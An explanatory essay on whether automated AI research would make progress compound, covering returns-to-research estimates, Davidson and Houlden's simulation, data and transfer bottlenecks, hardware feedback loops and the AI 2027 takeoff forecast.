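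A large part of AI research still consists of well-specified tasks with measurable results, such as making a training program run faster or filtering data to improve a model's predictions. An AI that gets better at these tasks can speed up research even if it improves at nothing else. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the assessment's reliance on tasks with clear answers as one of its limitations, but still considers its central finding significant and thinks AI is probably helping researchers build better AI sooner.

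For now, AI helps by assisting human researchers. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

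## Would the gains compound or run out?

Better AI speeds up AI research, but this effect is probably too weak today to keep AI progress accelerating on its own. It would be much stronger if AI did all of the research. Estimates for that case differ on whether the gains would compound or run out.

Each improvement in AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But the next improvement takes more work, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The gains compound if research capacity grows faster than the work each new improvement takes.

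Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in their Forethought report. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes just over a month. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

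### Evidence that improvements get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors studied research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress took more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Suppose a fixed number of researchers improves a technology by 10% in the first year and by the same absolute amount each year after. Once the technology is twice as good, the yearly gain is only 5%, and the industry needs twice as many researchers to get back to 10%. Studies of software and AI methods also suggest that a fixed workforce's progress would keep slowing.

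This is good evidence against acceleration with a fixed workforce. But if AI does the research, every improvement also enlarges the workforce, so we need to know how quickly the work gets harder. Computer chips are one example. Davidson estimated that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. These figures may be somewhat too high. But at five halvings per doubling, each halving takes only about 15% more research than the one before. Chip research did get harder, as Bloom and his co-authors found, but so slowly that progress would have accelerated sharply if each halving had also doubled the research workforce.

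### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson measure how quickly the work gets harder using the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

1. If total research effort so far is *E*, software efficiency is proportional to *E*^*r*. To double efficiency, researchers must therefore multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*).
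2. The effort needed for each doubling grows by the same factor, 2^(1/*r*), from one doubling to the next.
3. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce doubles.
4. The time a doubling takes is the work divided by the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes equally long. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last but only 0.89 times as long. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. The table shows both cases, starting from a first doubling of two months.

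| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Length if *r* = 1.2 | Total time | Length if *r* = 0.7 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2.0 months | 2.0 | 2.0 months | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1.8 months | 3.8 | 2.7 months | 4.7 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 1.6 months | 5.4 | 3.6 months | 8.3 |
| 4th | 16 times | 1.4 months | 6.8 | 4.9 months | 13.2 |
| 5th | 32 times | 1.3 months | 8.0 | 6.6 months | 19.8 |

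Software becomes 32 times as efficient in both cases, after 8 months in one and 20 months in the other, so gains that run out can still be large. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month, an *r* of 0.7 would give about a 30-fold improvement in just under a year. They think this is roughly how fast the capacity of the best AI systems grows now, with more chips and better software combined. Progress would then slow, but AI would already be far better at research than the systems that had just automated it.

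### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, who measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The estimate for algorithms in general is Eth and Davidson's own.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
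| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the gains could either compound or run out. A count of researchers also misses changes in their ability. If image recognition attracted many weaker researchers as it grew, real research effort rose more slowly than the count, and *r* was higher than 1.4. Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found an *r* at least as high for language models.

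The figure for algorithms in general rests on much weaker evidence. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. But most programmers don't design algorithms, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of how much research went into algorithms.

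Getting from image recognition to frontier AI takes several adjustments:

- The image recognition figure covers only the efficiency of training, but better fine-tuning, better scaffolding and faster-running models multiply its benefits. Eth and Davidson think this could raise *r* by a factor of up to 2.
- Better software also gives AI new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss. They think this could plausibly double *r* again.
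- To allow for a fixed supply of computing power, Eth and Davidson roughly halve their estimate.

The halving alone lowers 1.4 to 0.7, and adding both increases in full gives 2.8. The adjustments affect the result more than the measurement does, and they are largely guesses. Eth and Davidson end up with a range of about 0.5 to 2.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the returns at frontier companies directly. They assume that algorithmic progress triples efficiency every year, and that research effort, which they define to include computing power as well as people, also triples. This gives returns of 1. But the efficiency figure covers only pre-training. For the whole process of building a model, they cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly progress, which would give returns of 1.1 and 2.1. These returns would be lower on a fixed stock of chips, because part of the research effort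 would stop growing.

### Why the doublings would have to stop

If the doublings in the *r* = 1.2 case kept getting shorter, infinitely many would fit into about 18 months, though nobody seems to expect that. Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that infinite growth in a finite time would require the time between one AI system and its improved successor to shrink towards zero. He thinks this is very unlikely because training and testing a new system will always take some time.

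Progress could still accelerate enormously without that. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months, and successive rounds make AI 2, 4 and 16 times as capable. Capability would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite after any number of rounds. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more natural to expect than the infinite kind. He says models like Eth and Davidson's mostly describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers of the same ability. He regards such models as something like a lower bound, because the researchers could also become more intelligent.

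Software must also have some physical limit, because a fixed stock of chips can do only a limited amount of computation. *r* would fall towards zero as software approached that limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. The first AI systems that could do all AI research would probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. This suggests that software could become much more efficient before it learned with as little computation as a person does. If AI takes over the research earlier, the limit is likely to be further away, and *r* is more likely to still be above 1.

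Gains could run out much sooner if AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues point out. If AI can improve only a procedure that takes half of the computing power, training can at most become twice as efficient. Similarly, if a company's kernels use half of a chip's capacity, better kernels can at most double the chip's output. Progress would then come in a spurt that ended unless AI also learned to improve the remaining parts. Such spurts seem likely, because AI is better at problems with quick, cheap tests than at designing new kinds of model.

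### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate what would happen after full automation if the supply of chips stayed fixed. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, which provides 900 times as much labour. To account for uncertainty, they run the simulation many times with different values for three main inputs.

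| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (*r*) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Further gain in efficiency before software reaches its limit | 6 to 16 factors of ten | not given |

The limit is the most speculative of these. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient, or four factors of ten, before it matched human learning. The rest comes from their guesses about how much more efficient it could become with better data and learning methods.

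The simulation adjusts the formula for doubling times to account for duplicated work. Researchers who work in parallel partly repeat what others are doing, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, where a *p* below 1 represents this loss. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last instead of 89%. When *r* is below 1, the loss also makes progress slow down more gently.

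The value of *r* also falls by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at the median of 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Software would by then be between 10 and about 460 times as efficient as at the start, depending on how far away the limit is. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, so even in a run where progress accelerates, most of the doublings come after the acceleration has ended.

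Davidson and Houlden report the probability that several years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year or in four months. The last column shows the probabilities if research sped up at the start and then continued at a constant pace, with no compounding and no limit.

| Amount of progress | Time taken | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
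| 3 years or more | 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

The last column follows from the range of initial speed-ups. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent progress and chips the rest. Making three years of progress in one year without new chips would therefore require six years' worth of software progress. Their range gives a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least six, which is almost the same as the simulation's result. The headline figures for one year therefore depend mostly on a guess about how much faster research would go on the first day, and little on compounding. Compounding speeds progress up in some runs and slows it down in others, and over a year these effects roughly cancel. Compounding matters much more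 to the chance of a sudden burst lasting a few months.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. One source is a survey in which five AI researchers guessed how much this amount of extra labour would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. The simulation also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers on this from the same company data. If labour can't make up for the shortage, both the initial speed-up and the later gains would be smaller. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the chips that companies would probably keep adding.

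Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They are more confident of the broad pattern, in which progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

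### Naam's estimate for today's loop

Naam estimates from "our best current data" that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

Whether the gains compound depends on how much AI adds to research effort as it improves. Doubling the efficiency of AI methods raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. So a 4.5-point gain must double research effort to maintain the pace of progress, and more than double it to speed progress up. This works out at roughly 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to maintain the pace, switching to it would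 have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured how much a point adds, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which would make the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

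But they think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey, which they also cite, put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. That would be only 2% to 4% a point, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. For it to be five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, AI must have multiplied Anthropic's research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 since February 2025. This is possible because research effort includes computing power for experiments, so it rises less than researchers' productivity.

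The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last six points, each of them added 26%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but don't rule out that it soon could be.

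### The input behind the disagreement

The apparent conflict between Naam's estimate and Davidson and Houlden's simulation comes more from different assumptions about how much of the research AI does than from disagreement about how hard improvements are to find. Naam describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, so a better model adds only a little to the total. Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI does all the research, and assume that doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the labour it supplies.

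Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much this matters. They cite evidence that one more index point makes AI labour as valuable as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the effect on its total research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. The table applies this rule and assumes returns to research of 1. At a strength of 1, the loop can just sustain itself.

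| Share of research budget spent on running AI researchers | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| 55% | 0.54 to 1.07 |

At a share of 10%, the loop is five to ten times too weak, the same range as Naam's estimate. At 55%, the weight Greenblatt's rule gives to labour, its strength is close to 1, and Davidson and Houlden's median *r* is also close to the borderline. The same model can therefore produce both results. Cunningham and colleagues know of no public data on the share, but think it is probably still low. It may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that coding agents use had grown a hundredfold.

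If the returns to research were 2.1, as the estimate of tenfold yearly progress implies, every figure in the last column would roughly double. The loop could then sustain itself once AI researchers took between a quarter and a half of the budget. But this uncertainty is only about a factor of two, while raising AI researchers' share of the budget from 5% to 55% makes the loop 11 times as strong.

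Naam's estimate is therefore a reasonable description of the loop in 2026 but a poor guide to what would follow full automation. Two of the model's makers, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, are more cautious about what it shows. They wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their input estimates were "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* goes further, describing preliminary evidence that feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

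More evidence of diminishing returns would not necessarily support Naam. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. That is correct, but ideas also get harder to find when *r* is 1.2. Rising costs would stop the gains from compounding only if they rose faster than AI could add researchers.

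### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. If each improvement leads to another one 60% as large, the total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. Naam estimates that the loop has 10% to 20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which would multiply the original improvement by only 1.11 to 1.25. METR's guess implies that AI had already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Naam's estimate because models also become more useful to researchers when companies train them with more computing power, and those gains don't depend on AI improving its own methods.

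*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. Each improvement leads to larger effects in the next round of development if the number is above 1, and the effects die away if it is below 1. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, if something else is driving it. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can grow while cases are still few.

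Gains could also compound through revenue, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could keep progress accelerating even when better software alone could not, though they expect it to work more slowly than software improvements. So far, outside investors have paid for much of the spending. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but investors' expectations still affect the companies' budgets more than current sales do. If investors lost confidence, the supply of new chips could slow just when research depended on it most.

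## Would automated AI research produce superintelligence in every field?

Automated AI research would probably produce systems that beat the best experts wherever the work happens on a computer and the results are quick to check. Superintelligence in medicine, management, war and physical work is much less certain, because AI would need practice in those fields, most of it outside a data centre.

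Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project has separate names for the two achievements. A superhuman AI researcher can take over AI research but may be good at little else. A top-expert-dominating AI could automate all white-collar work, though the term does not cover physical work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second.

Skill at AI research might carry over to other fields, so that a system that plans good machine-learning experiments also plans good ones in chemistry. Or the system might be poor at chemistry but build a successor that is good at it. Sceptics who say that software engineering isn't what holds AI back can doubt both possibilities.

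### Models get good at what they practise

Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) was partly a response to AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Lambert argued that rising benchmark scores make AI look more general than it is. Models often score close to zero on a new benchmark and nearly solve it 18 months later, but companies treat these benchmarks as training goals and sometimes pay millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to the test. Lambert wrote that researchers master fields "when we focus on them, not really by accident".

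He also saw no sign that language models would follow AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became far better at the board game Go than any person. That judgement now looks wrong for mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about 18 months later. His explanation of AlphaGo's success has held up better. The program had to deal with nothing outside the game, so it could play millions of games and always learn who had won. Mathematics is similar because a computer can check a proof, but an AI can't practise this way in a hospital or on a battlefield.

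Computing power alone doesn't make a model general. As Mechanize points out in *Sweatshop data is over*, AlphaGo Zero took more computing power to train than GPT-3 but could only play Go. GPT-3 could write essays and code because it had learned from a huge range of text. Mechanize concludes that experts' unwritten knowledge is now the bottleneck. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, but the conclusion could still be right.

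Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that one Mechanize engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single failure seen in a frontier model. He doubts that anyone could reach superintelligence one fix at a time. Automated engineers could build these environments much faster, though. Environments that teach a model to use a computer take a lot of routine software engineering, according to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, and AI is already good at that. But the automated engineers might not know what good work looks like in the field they are simulating.

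### Data that nobody has recorded

Reed argues that for most kinds of work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. A model can learn to give convincing advice about a board game and still play it badly, since its training rewarded advice that sounded right. Reed compares this to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Models have even less to learn from when the task is closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group. He is also fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

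Companies can pay experts to produce some of the missing data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel writes that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who complete example tasks and write rules for grading them. Models need so many examples because they learn little from each one. A person hears and reads roughly 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), about 50,000 to a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

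Larger models learn more from each example, but not by enough to close the gap. Patel's argument uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its size, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that no model can avoid. *A* and *B* are constants.

1. If a developer balances size and data to get the lowest error from a given amount of computing power, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82 times, the data term.
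2. An infinitely large model would have no size term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error.
3. The developer could therefore use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, less data.

Patel rounds this to ten. Models need thousands to millions of times more data than people, so scaling up current designs can't explain or match how people learn. The researcher Ilya Sutskever made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

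### Experiments that take years

Some knowledge comes only from slow experiments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this point as part of a broader argument about how quickly AI will spread. Their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal technologies even though both transformed the world. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after about 40 years, once owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy for similar reasons.

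Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He and his co-author had earlier said, in a passage quoted by O'Reilly, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to their framework. He now says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The concession is small, because he also argues that self-improvement, human-like AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate, and that none implies another. An AI might build its successor by testing thousands of small changes and keeping whatever worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". That could make models much faster and cheaper without making them more creative.

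His main example of an outside limit is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. If a drug takes two years to invent and ten to test, an AI that invented drugs instantly would only cut the total from twelve years to ten. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If half of them passed their trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would still take ten years to test.

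Slow drug trials would do more to limit what a superintelligence could achieve than to prevent one from existing. The best human pharmacologists have to wait for trials too. An AI that designed much better drugs than they do would already be superintelligent in pharmacology before the first trial ended, even though nobody could be sure of it yet. Slow trials would prevent such an AI from existing only if it had to learn from their results. In that case it would learn slowly, because a trial can take ten years, whereas a model can practise writing kernels thousands of times a day.

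Narayanan also argues that some tasks have limits no intelligence can overcome. For example, because weather is chaotic, nobody will ever predict it precisely a year ahead. He and Kapoor think a surprising number of tasks have such limits and that people are already close to them. If so, AI could not greatly exceed the best experts at those tasks. But weather is an unusually clear case, and AI's recent results in mathematics show that people were far from the limit in that field. Nobody knows how close people are to the limit in management or military strategy.

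He adds that people are limited mostly by their learning and tools, not by their biology, so better AI makes human experts better too. On this view, the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. This comparison matters a great deal for who stays in control, but it doesn't show that AI will fall short of superintelligence, because a person might add very little to a system that is already much better than they are.

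### How far skills have carried over

Patel's best example of transfer is the reasoning model. Patel says researchers first developed these models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that they are now useful in many fields. But companies were also buying expert data in those other fields, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from mathematics and code. A better test would be to train a model's reasoning only on mathematics and code, then compare its progress in other fields with that of a model trained on those fields too.

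AI models have produced some impressive results outside mathematics. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, describes a historian who used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. A Stanford physicist also published a proposal about quantum gravity after working with GPT-6 Astra for months. These cases show that the models can do useful expert work in fields where answers are harder to check, but not how often they fail at it. Because the physicist was involved for months, it is also hard to know how much the model could have done alone.

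Other evidence suggests that AI skills transfer unevenly between fields. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. In METR's tests, models that excelled at coding failed to design useful AI evaluations. Skills don't always transfer within software either. Reed cites a finding that maintainers of the projects in SWE-Bench would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept.

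Reliability has also improved much more slowly than accuracy. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it only those, but if it fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to recognise mistakes, and the severity of failures. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An AI can therefore be very good at research, where one success in ten may be worth having, and still be too unreliable to run a hospital ward.

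An AI that mastered AI research would probably be better than today's models at many other things, but it could still be worse than experts in many fields. Whether it led to superintelligence in those fields would depend mostly on what it built next.

### Building a better learner

Automated researchers could address the shortage of data by looking for a method that learns from as few examples as people do. Patel reports in his essay on data that this is the AI companies' plan for jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems. Human brains show that such learning is possible, but it may not be possible on today's chips, and AI systems with none of that ability may be unable to discover how it works.

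A reader of Interconnects made this case in a reply to Lambert's 2025 essay. The reader argued that even if people would take a long time to make AI good at real-world fields, superhuman AI researchers could work out how. For work that is hard to check, they could find better ways to check it or rely on skills carrying over from other work, as many of today's abilities already do. Lambert answered that current gains don't seem to be producing models with better logic, scientific reasoning or intuition. The reader agreed that this could be an important crux, since speeding up research won't solve a part of the problem on which it makes no progress.

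In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert accepts more of the optimists' case. He expects AI to automate engineering and basic research on models, and thinks the resulting models might be able to replace most remote workers. But he thinks agents will be good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. In fine-tuning, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other tasks. He also worries that automated research won't discover new approaches such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. If he is right, automated research won't make the discovery that would help most in other fields.

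Patel expects expert-level AI in every field shortly after AI research is automated, because he thinks better AI research would improve AI's abilities in general. GPT-6 is still worse than people at most jobs, but it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. If automated researchers made that much progress again in a single year, he expects the resulting AI to be as general as a person and soon better than people at everything.

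GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so Patel is imagining about six years of progress in one. That is within the range of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. But the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 also depended on a vast increase in chips and, according to Patel, on data from experts in one skill after another. Better algorithms would not necessarily replace the extra chips or the expert data. Patel's study with Jerry Han doesn't show whether they could, because it covered public datasets for pre-training, not the expert examples that companies add later.

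Two forecasters disagree on this question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects models' need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated, leaving AI that learns fast from any kind of experience. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could improve so much with a fixed stock of chips and roughly the same real-world data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, agrees with Kokotajlo. In Patel's summary of his view (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), people would have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

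Reed answers that learning faster from data doesn't help if there is no data, and that researchers can't tell whether a learning method works without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The first point is right about what an AI would know when it was first deployed. But a new manager also starts with no record of how to run that particular company, and learns on the job. An AI that learned as quickly could do the same.

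His claim about testing is weaker. Human learning evolved in small groups of foragers who never performed surgery or designed chips, yet the same brains can learn to do both. AI researchers could also test a method on fields they already have data for. They could, for example, leave all legal material out of training and then see how fast the system learned law. This would test the method much better than a familiar benchmark would, though it would still show only how the system learned from written material.

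Simulation could replace real practice where the rules are known. A drone can learn to fly in a simulator because physicists understand flight well enough to simulate it. It is much harder to simulate how an enemy would adapt to the drone, or whether customers would buy a new product. Reed argues that the information needed to simulate a market doesn't exist until people make their choices, so even a perfect simulator would lack it.

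An AI could therefore need real experience even if it learned very efficiently, but it could collect that experience in parallel. If 10,000 copies each worked in a different company for a week, they would gain almost 200 years of experience in total. If they could combine what they learned, they would master many office jobs quickly. But they would not have seen how any decision turned out a year later, and judging such long-term results is much of what a good manager or general has to do.

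### Chips, factories and robots

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. One works through software running on existing chips, and the other two involve hardware, which makes them slower because they depend on the physical world. The waiting times below reflect how the chip industry works today.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | What each round has to wait for |
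|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the software around models | Experiments and training runs, which take days to months |
| Chip design | Chips and the technology for making them | Production of the new chips, which takes months, or years if factories need new equipment |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through more factories and robots | Construction of factories, which usually takes two years or more |

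AI could shorten the design work for a new chip from years to days, but an advanced chip still takes about three months to manufacture. The new chips would also be a small part of the total at first. Suppose a company has 300,000 chips and buys another 100,000 every year. If AI makes the new ones twice as powerful, after a year the company has the equivalent of 500,000 old chips instead of 400,000, which is only 25% more computing power.

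Building more factories is slower still. If robots and AI could double the number of chip factories every two years, tenfold growth would take almost seven years, whereas software became 32 times as efficient in eight months in the earlier example with returns to research of 1.2. But the loop in chip production could continue long after software approached its limits, because it adds physical resources instead of using existing ones more efficiently.

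The hardware loops also require AI to be good at things other than AI research. It would have to develop new materials, run supply chains, manage construction and eventually do physical work. If its skills in AI research didn't carry over to those fields, AI would depend on people to expand its supply of chips. If they did, AI would get some of the practice it had been missing in the factories.

Robots are the clearest example of what better learning could do. Patel notes that a person can learn within hours to operate a humanoid robot or robot arm remotely. Yet millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI to do complex, open-ended physical tasks. So existing robots could do much more than AI can make them do, and an AI that learned as fast as a person could use them without waiting for better machines. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to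 fold laundry at roughly human speed, though that is still far from being able to build a chip factory.

AI companies could start building without waiting for robots by hiring people to do the physical work while AI planned it and dealt with problems as they came up. AI would need to be good at managing construction, but not at laying pipes. The companies would still need land, electricity and specialised machines, and most of the firms that supply those machines already have long waiting lists.

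## When do forecasters expect it, and how fast would it go?

Forecasts from November 2026 range from a good chance of superintelligence within a year to full automation in about 2040. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether a shortage of computing power will hold back research, whether gains will compound, and whether skill at AI research will carry over to other fields.

### The scenario "AI 2027"

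The best-known forecast of a fast take-off is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Second Thoughts' critical reading of it, *When Decades Become Days*, calls it the most extensive explanation so far of how AI could transform the world. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in March 2027, surpasses the best human researchers in August and becomes superintelligent in December.

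The *AI 2027* writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later because delays could last decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* how they estimated the time between milestones. The table's third column shows how many times faster AI software would improve than with people alone. The fourth shows how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help or more chips.

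| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Human years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any person | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
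| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, vastly better than any person | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The forecast therefore fits 118 years of human research into about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated this by letting the speed-up rise gradually from each milestone to the next. If it rises exponentially from *a* to *b*, work that would take people *H* years takes

*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years.

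This gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.3 years, for the 19 years of work after the superhuman AI researcher. Their simulation gives the same result. The last 95 years of work take about two months.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up continuing to rise. If it stayed at 25 times, the 114 years of work that remain after the superhuman AI researcher is built would take about four and a half years. If it stayed at 8 times, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation of full automation, the work would take about 14 years.

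### Where the numbers came from

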